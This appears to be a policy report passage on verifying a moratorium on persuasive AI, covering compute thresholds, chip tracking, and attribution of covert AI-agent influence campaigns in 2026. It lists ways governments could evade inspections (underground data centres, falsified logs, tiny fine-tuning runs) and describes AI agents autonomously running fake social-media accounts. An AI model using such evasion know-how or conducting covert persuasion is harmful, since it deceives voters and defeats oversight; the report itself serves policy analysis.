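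Some states argue that an operation can violate another country's sovereignty without coercion. Britain rejects such a rule for cyber operations, and the states that accept one mostly mean it to cover damage to computers or interference with government functions. Covert persuasion is therefore probably lawful in most cases unless it is combined with something else, such as vote tampering. A treaty prohibiting it would create a new obligation that bound only the states that joined.

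### The promises compared

| Promise | Who took part, and with what limits | How others showed a violation | What followed | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Soviet clause, 1921 | Britain and Soviet Russia | Intercepted messages | Ultimatum in 1923, break in 1927 | Some, for short periods |
| Roosevelt–Litvinov letters, 1933 | US and Soviet Union; US promise subject to its constitution | An open congress in Moscow | A protest, which Moscow rejected | Little or none |
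| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | Germany, Italy, Japan and the US stayed out | Arbitration or a court available | Four Western members left in the 1980s | No clear effect |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 20 | Most states; many Western reservations; China has not ratified | Review by a UN committee | Criticism without penalties | Some national laws, but no clear effect on foreign propaganda |
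| UN declaration, 1981 | 120 for, 22 against | No procedure | Not binding | No clear effect |
| Obama–Xi pledge, 2015 | US and China; commercial theft only | Evidence from hacked networks | Accusations and criminal charges from 2018 | A fall in known intrusions; cause disputed |
| Russian offers from 2017 | US declined | Not applicable | No agreement | Untested |
| Code of conduct, 2011 and 2015 | Russia, China and partners; Western opposition | No procedure | Not adopted | Untested |

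Only two of the eight promises seem to have changed what a government did abroad, and neither did so for long. In both cases, the accuser had evidence from the other side's messages or from its own computers, and the accused risked losing something it wanted soon. In 1923 that was trade, and in 2015 it was a successful summit without sanctions. The 1933 letters were clearly worded and openly violated, but Washington valued its new relations with Moscow too much to give them up. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the cause of one is disputed.

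These promises are also weak precedents for persuasion. In 1923 Moscow conceded mostly on trawlers, compensation and eventually two envoys, and its agents had sent money and cartridges as well as spread propaganda. The 2015 pledge did not concern opinion. None of these cases clearly shows a government giving up an effective means of persuading foreigners because it had promised to.

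## Checking that persuasive models are not being built or kept

Britain could confront the Soviet government in 1923 because it had read Soviet telegrams. A moratorium on developing persuasive AI would need evidence before any system had been used on foreign voters. Each government would have to check that no laboratory in the other countries was training or storing such a system. Verification covers all the procedures for doing this, from satellite photographs to interviews with staff.

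Most published work on verifying AI agreements deals with very powerful general systems that people might lose control of, rather than with persuasion. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one of the most detailed designs, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans.

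Their draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to move the chips into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

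The draft relies on hardware because software is hard to detect. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ten verification methods and the ways a determined government could evade each one. The table groups the ten methods into eight.

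| Method | What it observes | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Heat, cooling equipment and building work at large data centres | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster of chips | Mask the consumption, or put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs and financial records | Purchases and shipments of AI chips | Use shell companies, older chips or chips made at home |
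| Inspection of chip factories | The number and type of chips produced | Conceal some of the production |
| Inspection of data centres | Serial numbers, activity logs and total computing power | Conceal hardware or falsify the logs |
| Chips that report on themselves | Where a chip is, and whether it is doing a forbidden job | Alter the chip or its built-in software, or fake its location |
| Inspection of AI developers | Code, training records and the answers of staff | Conceal code, or use an organisation not registered as a developer |
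| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Tighten secrecy and keep the team small |

The methods work better together because one may detect what another misses. A government that hides a data centre underground still has to buy chips and power them, so its electricity use could reveal the site even if it bought the chips through a shell company.

New chips are the easiest to track. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave a handful of sites. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research institute Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million chips to an owner, but its catalogue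 of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips could remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

Small sites are the hardest to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can spot. A data centre with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

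Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are computing without reading a company's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe several ways to do this. The owner could declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still run a trained model for users, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that most such techniques need years of development.

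*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The method does not address whether a declared job is allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, including during sessions in which the researchers had hidden training inside a job declared as answering users.

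An agreement could also have inspectors test the models. They would need to be sure that they were testing the model the owner really used, and that neither side could steal anything during the test. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. A persuasion test would also need human listeners.

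Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which no instrument can measure. Scher and colleagues would use both to check their draft's ban on certain kinds of AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Even so, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that published verification methods could serve as a guide for evaders.

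### The size of a persuasion run

All the checks on hardware look for something big, and making an existing model more persuasive is a small job. A rough calculation shows how small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Two of them run the text through the model, and four work out how to correct it. Suppose that somebody gives a model with 8 billion parameters further training on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words:

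6 × 8,000,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 1/200,000 of the 10²⁴ limit and 1/2,000 of the level at which monitoring would start. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a single chip would finish in a little over three hours. The 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take about 13 minutes.

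Published experiments suggest that 100 million tokens is the right order of magnitude. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 100,000 general conversations to teach downloaded models to converse, then trained some of those models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. If each conversation were 2,000 tokens long, the two steps together would use about 220 million tokens.

But the calculation leaves out the step that worked, which used a separate reward model to pick the best replies. The team made this model by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's size. If a government instead trained the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, on the same number of conversations, it would need about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s could do this in half a day, and the total would still be about 3,700 times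 below the limit.

Other projects have been similarly small. *PersuaRL* (2026) trained models to hold persuasive conversations about insurance, and each model took 25 to 28 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Even at full speed, the chip could not have performed more than about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and two colleagues in Toulouse tested an 8-billion-parameter model on American participants. Further training on persuasive texts made the model 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive than its previous version, a small effect. This result calls for some caution because GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in the same experiment, contrary to most studies.

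Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in current treaty proposals. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, they cover *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The last column compares each ban with the example run of 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Proposal | Ban starts at | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Size of the ban threshold relative to the example |
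|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | 208,000 times (21,000 for post-training) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified | 2.1 million times |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 208 million times |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 208 million times |

Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little computing they take. This requirement might legally cover persuasion training, but inspectors would have no physical sign that the training had happened.

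*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that experts disagree about whether a limit should count post-training at all. Counting it would make little difference for persuasion, because the example run would add only 0.0006% to the roughly 7.5 × 10²³ operations used in the original training of Llama-3.1-8B. Even the strictest of the four drafts would have allowed that original training if the authorities approved and monitored it.

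These thresholds suit the danger they were designed for, but lowering them would not make them work for persuasion. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. To catch the example run, the agency would have to lower it to what one chip can do in a few hours. It would then have to monitor every university department and start-up, and many homes too, since a good gaming computer could probably complete the run in a day or two.

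Most of the other checks would also miss such a run. Slowing the connections between groups of chips has no effect on a job that fits on one chip. Rerunning a declared job would confirm only that someone had trained a small model on text, which companies routinely do for customer service.

Inspectors are more likely to discover a covert project through the people involved than through its chips. The most direct way to learn what persuades people is to test it on many participants. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000, any of whom could have told a journalist. But a covert project could avoid recruiting participants. Dalmiere and colleagues trained their model on arguments and ratings that the AI company Anthropic had published. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training models with 3 billion parameters to persuade another model, a step that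 needed no human listeners. The small models improved, even at persuading models they had not trained with, but they remained weaker than leading models, and a model changing its answer is poor evidence of how voters would respond. A government that already runs influence operations could also learn from how the public reacts to them. Its team could be as small as the four-person team in Toulouse, which would make the project easier to keep secret than one with hundreds of staff.

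### Copies that exist already

A moratorium would also have to cover models that already exist. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem, so a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the owner could have copied any of them elsewhere before inspectors arrived. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

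Developers have been publishing persuasive models for years, and nobody has a full list of who downloaded them. A moratorium could require websites to remove these models and forbid developers to publish better ones. That would keep the models from many casual users, but an intelligence service would presumably have saved the ones it wanted before negotiations ended.

Models can also spread without their developers' consent, through leaks or theft. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum. Better security would make such losses rarer, but a state that stole a model would keep quiet about it, and the company might never notice. The company's own government could then declare in good faith that the model was secure.

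Someone can imitate a strong model without a break-in, by putting many questions to it and training a weaker model on the answers. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 making Alpaca this way, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The 100,000 general conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used had also come from ChatGPT. However, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that imitators picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. That defect would be serious in a medical assistant but might matter much less in a persuader, because listeners seldom notice false claims.

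The further open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the more an operator loses by relying on them. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2025, measured general ability, and the gap changes with every major release. For persuasion, even a large gap would be easy to close. In the 2025 experiments, adding a reward model, which takes very little computing power, made open-weight models more persuasive than a tenfold increase in the computing power used for their original training would have.

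Inspectors could instead try to control the chips that run the models, but Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on just a few. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model holds a million conversations, roughly the number Chen and colleagues expected from a nationwide American advert. It writes 3,000 tokens in each conversation, drafts every reply 12 times, and has a reward model of the same size choose the best draft. Even at a tenth of their full speed, the 16 unmonitored H100s would finish in little more than a week.

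A moratorium could stop the stock of models from improving, but that would also keep stolen or hoarded models useful for longer. Such models normally go out of date within a year or two. If everyone else obeyed the moratorium, they would remain as good as any in the world.

### What inspection would give away

Inspectors would learn more if governments let them read training data, instructions and logs, but such access can endanger the country that grants it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no method does both, governments go on arming even when an agreement would save them all money. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors searching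 for banned weapons could also learn how the regime protected itself.

The evidence most useful to inspectors is often the most sensitive. The training data for a country's vaccine chatbot would show what changes the minds of people there, and a hostile government might want that information more than the chatbot itself. The logs of a general assistant contain its users' private conversations. An inspector with enough access to test a model thoroughly might also be able to copy it, and so spread the technology the agreement was meant to contain.

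Sealed chips and digital fingerprints reduce the problem by letting an inspector confirm one fact without seeing anything else. An inspector can use them to confirm that a training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, for example, but not what the developer intended.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to control than others. If military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is least likely when both conditions hold, as they do for persuasive AI. Harmless chatbots are easy to redirect to persuasion, and banks, ministries and armies all use general models.

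### The American and Soviet inspections

Countries that deeply distrust each other can still agree to intrusive inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union at first relied mostly on satellites to check each other's missiles. Later treaties required them to declare the number, type and location of the weapons covered and to admit each other's inspectors. They accepted this for intermediate-range missiles before extending it to long-range ones, which mattered more to them. New START, the last treaty in the series, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems, though few serious attempts at cheating are known.

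The inspectors could even check for a banned missile that resembled a permitted one. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and was built at the same factory, in Votkinsk. American inspectors lived near the factory and could X-ray missile containers leaving it, while Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Utah.

This worked because missiles were large and left the factory through known gates. Inspectors who measured them learned little else of value, and satellites gave each side an independent check. One hidden missile among thousands would have changed little. A dangerous number would have taken years to build, so the other side would have had time to discover the violation and respond.

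Much of this also applies to the chips for frontier training. They come from very few factories, large data centres are visible from space, and the United States and China could inspect each other on roughly equal terms. But as Scher noted in his talk, companies own most of the technology, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Private ownership need not rule out inspections, since international inspectors already visit civilian nuclear plants.

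Most of these conditions do not hold for small persuasive models. Inspectors cannot catch a model file leaving through a factory gate, and examining the file would not reveal its purpose the way an X-ray could identify a missile. One hidden copy is also as useful as a thousand, because its owner can make the rest in an afternoon. However, governments could accept a higher risk of missing a violation than they could with nuclear missiles.

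A failure in nuclear inspection is a closer parallel. For years the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system considerably because Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Wider powers would help less with persuasive models, because inspectors would be looking for a file and one chip rather than industrial plants and nuclear material.

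### What inspectors could certify

With enough political will, inspectors could probably confirm that nobody was training new frontier models. Scher and Thiergart think that many AI agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because physical access to data centres can often make up for verification techniques that are not ready. But a halt to training would only modestly limit AI persuasion, since larger models are only slightly more persuasive. Few governments would give up the medical, scientific and commercial benefits of larger models just to prevent a few points of opinion change.

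Inspectors could also check the big public assistants. A service with a hundred million users is impossible to hide, and its operator could run it on sealed chips that prove the public is using the same model the inspectors tested. The companies that run these assistants already have the foreign audience that a covert operator lacks, so checking them would address an important part of the danger. Inspectors would have to check the assistant's instructions as well as the model, and keep checking for as long as the service ran, because adding one sentence to the instructions can be enough to give the assistant a political slant.

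No currently foreseeable method could certify that a government had no small persuasive model. A moratorium that covered such models would depend on each government's word, backed by the chance that an insider would reveal a hidden model or that someone would detect its use.

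## Detecting covert use and tracing it to a state

A hidden model can persuade people only when its owner uses it, which requires accounts, internet connections and perhaps adverts. All of these leave records with other parties. An agreement could therefore rely on detecting the use of small models, even if they cannot be counted. But attributing that use to a government is much harder than noticing suspicious activity. Only governments would have signed the agreement, so an accuser would need evidence of which one was responsible, strong enough for other governments to accept.

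### From a post to a government

The first sign of covert use is usually a post or an account. Before Israel's election in October 2026, an account under the name Daniel Omer posted a picture whose caption seemed to wish Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator executed by firing squad in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters shared it as evidence of incitement against him. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts, thought the account appeared to be part of an Iranian operation. The words alone could not have settled who was behind it, because an angry Israeli might have written them.

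Investigators then look for links between accounts, and sometimes public posts are enough to reveal them. The newspaper Haaretz identified 1,653 accounts on X that posed as Iranians and promoted Netanyahu before the same election. According to The New Arab's *Fake Iranian accounts promoted Netanyahu in Israeli election*, two of them published 109 identical posts and replied within five minutes of each other to 232 posts by 53 other accounts. This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the investigation did not identify the operators, and both Netanyahu's office and his party denied involvement.

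Finding the operator generally takes private records, though careless operators leave public clues. NPR (2024) reported that the code of several websites in STOIC's campaign aimed at American lawmakers referred to "stoico", the firm's internet domain. Journalists needed documents to link the firm to its client, an Israeli ministry. According to The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign*, these showed that the ministry had hired STOIC after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The minister accused FakeReporter, which had found the clues in the code, of slander.

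| What investigators must establish | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is suspicious | Posts, pictures, account profiles | Anyone who can see them |
| The accounts form a network | Identical wording, timing, shared devices and connections | Researchers for the first two, platforms for the rest |
| Who operates it | Login records, payments, website code, instructions to chatbots | Platforms, AI companies, web hosts |
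| Who pays | Contracts, invoices, testimony from insiders | The firm, the client and their banks |
| Whether a government gave the order | Internal orders, budgets, intercepted messages | The accused government and foreign intelligence services |

The time needed to detect and trace a covert network varies widely. Meta removed one Russian network before the Hungarian election the network was trying to influence. According to The Record, an Iranian network had been running on X since 2024 when it reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, and Meta disrupted it late that year. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, reported that another network, aimed at Azerbaijan, had been active since 2022 when Meta removed it in early 2026. The STOIC documents became public about eight months after the Hamas attack.

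Firms that sell influence do not advertise their clients, so exposing them can take an elaborate deception. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how three reporters investigated Team Jorge, an Israeli group that sold election interference, by posing as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. They held talks with the group in July and August 2022 and met it in person that December. More than 100 journalists took part in the wider project. An investigation this large will rarely finish before the vote it concerns.

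### The campaigns of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had run influence campaigns with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to a summary in News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. The operators had built the agents on open-weight models from China. American officials and researchers considered the campaigns relatively crude, but counted them among the first in which agents had done nearly all the work.

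American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms. The public evidence is stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

The public evidence is fullest for Iran. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks earlier, describes what appears to be the same network, with four Facebook accounts and 31 on Instagram. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, connected only through American and Canadian servers, and tagged real journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed them. But Meta traced the network only to "actors in Iran", without naming the government. It said AI had generated some of the content but did not mention agents running the accounts. Public evidence for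 the claims that the campaign was state-backed and largely automated therefore depends on what officials and researchers told the New York Times.

Attribution claims can become stronger as they are repeated. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes the operators as "based in Iran" near the beginning and the campaign as "Iran-backed" further down. An Iranian diplomat answering a formal complaint would ask what evidence showed that Iran backed the campaign.

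For China, Meta's report describes no network from that period, so outsiders cannot compare the officials' account with the company's findings.

The Israeli firm IntelEye admitted using AI agents to control social media accounts but said it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded the firm in Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given control of them to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on Israeli politics before the election, some supporting Netanyahu and some opposing him. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Sellek told the New York Times the model had chosen the topics itself and that, in hindsight, IntelEye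 should have informed the platforms. A Meta spokesman described the activity as an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms.

Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, which does not need any particular message, but also with a firm building up accounts to rent out later. Genuine research usually leaves other evidence, such as a plan written beforehand, an ethics review, a warning to the platforms and published results. IntelEye's founder says it gave no warning. That weakens its defence, but does not show that anyone was paying for influence.

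A ban on covert use abroad would not have covered IntelEye, because its accounts took part in an Israeli debate and there is no public evidence that a state sponsored them. But a government caught running such accounts in another country could offer the same excuse. An agreement could therefore require anyone who runs a live test to register it beforehand with a neutral office. An unregistered test would then break the agreement, and nobody would have to prove intent.

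The other Israeli firm remains unnamed. Meta's report mentions a "commercial operation based in Israel" that used AI to mass-produce comments. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identified this operation as the unnamed firm, while ynet seems to have identified it as IntelEye.

### Where the companies' findings stop

Meta's report contains nine case studies besides its longer account of Doppelganger, the Russian operation Meta has tracked since 2022. Meta does not name a government as the operator or client in any of the nine. It reports links to "individuals in Russia", to Azerbaijanis living in Iran, and to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria who was behind a network supporting Ukraine's army. The unnamed Israeli operation, with 1,044 Instagram accounts and targets from France to Togo, probably worked for several clients.

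This caution is appropriate because a platform's records can show where somebody logged in but rarely who gave the order. Meta comes closest to tracing covert activity to a state in the case of ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. It attributes two networks to ANO Dialog, one that promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election and another that combined leading opinion polls with propaganda in Moldova, Africa and the United States. Its evidence connecting ANO Dialog to Doppelganger includes a contractor that both had hired. A Russian official could still say that ANO Dialog acted on its own, as Litvinov once said of the Comintern.

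Unlike platforms, AI companies can see what operators privately ask their models to do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial service had used its chatbot Claude to manage more than 100 personas and decide when each should comment, like or share. Anthropic considered the work consistent with a state campaign but could not confirm who the clients were.

Attributions also change. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) updated the company's attribution of a persistent Iranian operation, linking it to a group that researchers call Endless Mayfly. Correcting an attribution is easy for a company but would be much harder for a government that had already imposed penalties.

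### A detector that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that a social network has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are covert. A detector catches 99% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags:

- 990 covert accounts (99% of 1,000)
- 9,990 ordinary accounts (1% of 999,000)

Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged accounts, or 9%, are covert. The detector misclassifies a small share of the accounts it checks, but ordinary accounts are so numerous that it raises about ten false alarms for every covert account it finds.

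The result depends heavily on how common covert accounts are, which nobody knows. According to The Times of Israel, an Israeli television channel reported in January 2026 that about half of the politically active accounts on Israeli social media were bots. If half of the accounts in the example were covert, 99% of the flags would be correct. A government that believed that figure could make the same list of flagged accounts look like overwhelming proof.

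A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A different detector of the same accuracy, run on the 10,980 flagged accounts, would flag about 980 covert ones and 100 ordinary ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would overlap. For example, two detectors that look for foreign phrasing would both flag immigrants.

Detection is still possible, because a platform can have staff investigate the flagged accounts and can look for evidence that connects many accounts at once. But a government could not responsibly send the detector's list to another government as an accusation, because the accused state would find a few real people among the 9,990 and put them on television to discredit the rest of the case.

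Covert accounts also need not work for a state. If a tenth of those in the example did, they would make up 99 of the 10,980 flagged accounts, or fewer than 1%. Each later step of an investigation adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators have to establish that the accounts form a network, then identify its operator, the operator's client and the government behind the client. If they are 90% sure of each step, given that the earlier ones are right, they can be only about 66% sure of the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That may be enough for a newspaper to publish a careful article, but it is a weak basis for sanctions.

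### Labels and watermarks

Rules that require people to label AI-generated material work best on people who publish it openly. In July 2026 Israel's election committee ordered Religious Zionism, a party in the governing coalition, to take down a fake video of an opposition leader meeting the Palestinian president, because it carried no AI label. Labels have since become ubiquitous in Israeli campaign videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence is coming for Israel's voters*. The committee could enforce the law because the party had published the video itself, but it had no comparable way to make an anonymous network add labels.

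A watermark is a hidden signal that a detector can look for even if nobody has declared the use of AI. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a design for text in 2023. At every step, software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two lists and makes the model favour one of them. Text from any other source takes about half its words from the favoured list. The probability that at least 75 words in a 100-word passage come from that list by chance is about one in 3.5 million. But comments on social media are often as short as 16 words, and at that length the same proportion, 12 or more favoured words, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

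The larger weakness is that whoever runs the model decides whether to watermark its output. A company can watermark everything its chatbot writes, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it without a watermark, and can also use it to reword text from a watermarked chatbot.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that AI had produced the text, which is no longer unusual. Nearly nine in ten Israelis use ChatGPT, according to a survey cited in The Times of Israel's *Policing only deepfakes, Israel leaves chatbot-trusting voters exposed to real AI threat*, and many may let it polish their posts. Meta found generative AI in every network in its report, but it counted even a generated profile photo. The EU's figure for 2025 was only one in four, perhaps partly because it counts different things. A detector for AI text would therefore flag many honest people and could still miss operations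 whose writers are human.

Meta relies instead on behaviour, such as who controls an account, how it connects and which other accounts it acts with. This has worked so far, and Meta removed most of IntelEye's accounts automatically, according to ynet. However, Meta can describe only the cases it caught. It has also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they looked old enough to be genuine. An operator that gives each agent an old account, its own connection and its own habits will be harder to catch.

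### Hired firms, false flags and borrowed models

A government can hide its role in a propaganda campaign by having people in another country run it. One network of French and African pages, with about 184,000 followers, spread propaganda about Russian military cooperation in the Sahel. Meta traced the pages to operators in France and Spain, and concluded that they were freelancers, probably working for Russians who wanted to disguise the campaign's origin. An investigator who stopped at the operators would have blamed them and missed the probable Russian involvement.

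Some of the people involved in a covert operation may not know whom they work for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation that ran a research organisation in Latin America. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Questioning them would have revealed an Indian-themed research project but not any Russian involvement. OpenAI gave the operation the second-highest rating on its impact scale, higher than any it had disrupted before, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded to it. OpenAI did not identify who was ultimately in charge.

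OpenAI found the operation's internal reports, but these may be unreliable evidence because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Hired firms have a reason to claim false credit because they want to impress their clients. If another government had relied on these reports, it might have accused Russia of things Russia had not done.

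False flags go further by pointing to the wrong country. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Meta found the institute's accounts on its own platforms only after OpenAI shared information. The operators paid for some adverts in Guatemalan quetzals. The disguise was probably meant mainly to make the institute look independent of Moscow, but an outsider could also have mistaken the campaign for an Israeli operation.

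The model an operation uses is an equally poor guide to the state behind it. Iranian and Israeli operators used Chinese models, while Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT. A government that wanted to implicate China could download a Chinese model and leave instructions in Chinese where investigators would find them.

Investigators also lose their best source of evidence when operators download a model and run it themselves. OpenAI could read the Russian reports because the operators had typed them into its service. A developer has no such record of what people do with a copy on their own machines and cannot switch it off, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Companies that run closed services therefore catch operators who are careless or who want the strongest model. As open-weight models improve, fewer operators will have a reason to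 risk detection by using a closed service.

### Whose finding the parties would accept

Most of the public evidence comes from American companies and officials. Meta has some claim to even-handedness because it has exposed networks from Israel, Ukraine and France and once removed the Pentagon's fake accounts. But it chooses what to investigate, and it cannot publish its users' login records for others to check. Chinese companies hold similar records, but the United States would no more accept their findings than China would accept those of Meta or OpenAI.

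Governments also have reasons to accuse other states of covert interference. After Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in October 2026, he and his allies alleged that foreign governments had secretly financed Palestinian parties. The New Arab reported that Israel's attorney general thought there was too little evidence even to question the politicians concerned.

Romania acted on an accusation much faster. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported suspected Russian interference, including coordinated bots, in favour of Călin Georgescu, who won the round. Two weeks later the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had looked into one of the TikTok campaigns that helped him and traced it to a contract with a mainstream Romanian party. Both reports could be true, because Russia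 may have run other parts of the effort. But a state that retaliated against Russia over that campaign would have made a serious mistake.

An independent body could take such decisions away from the accuser. The best-known proposals concern cyberattacks, and the nearest working example concerns chemical weapons.

| Body | Who investigates | Advantage | Problem for persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
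| Microsoft's proposal (2016) | Experts from governments, companies and universities | Rival states would have a part in the finding | Experts might vote with their governments |
| RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) | Companies and researchers, without governments | No state could block a finding | No intelligence evidence, and many of the likely members are American |
| Chemical weapons investigators (since 2018) | Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A treaty gives them standing | States that lose the vote may reject the result |

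The third case shows what a treaty body can do without agreement among the great powers. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. The next year, over Russia's opposition, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible. In 2020 the investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but governments with no stake in the war still took it seriously.

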